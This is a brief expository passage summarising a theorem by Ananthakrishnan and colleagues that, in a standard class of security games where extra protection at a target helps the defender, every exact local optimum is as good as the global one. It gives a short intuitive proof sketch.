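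In a standard class of security games, by contrast, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every exact local optimum is as good for the defender as the global one. They assume that more protection at a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who strikes there. If the defender could do better, it is protecting all of the attacker's favourite targets too lightly. It can then improve its payoff by adding a little protection to each of them without changing which targets the attacker prefers.
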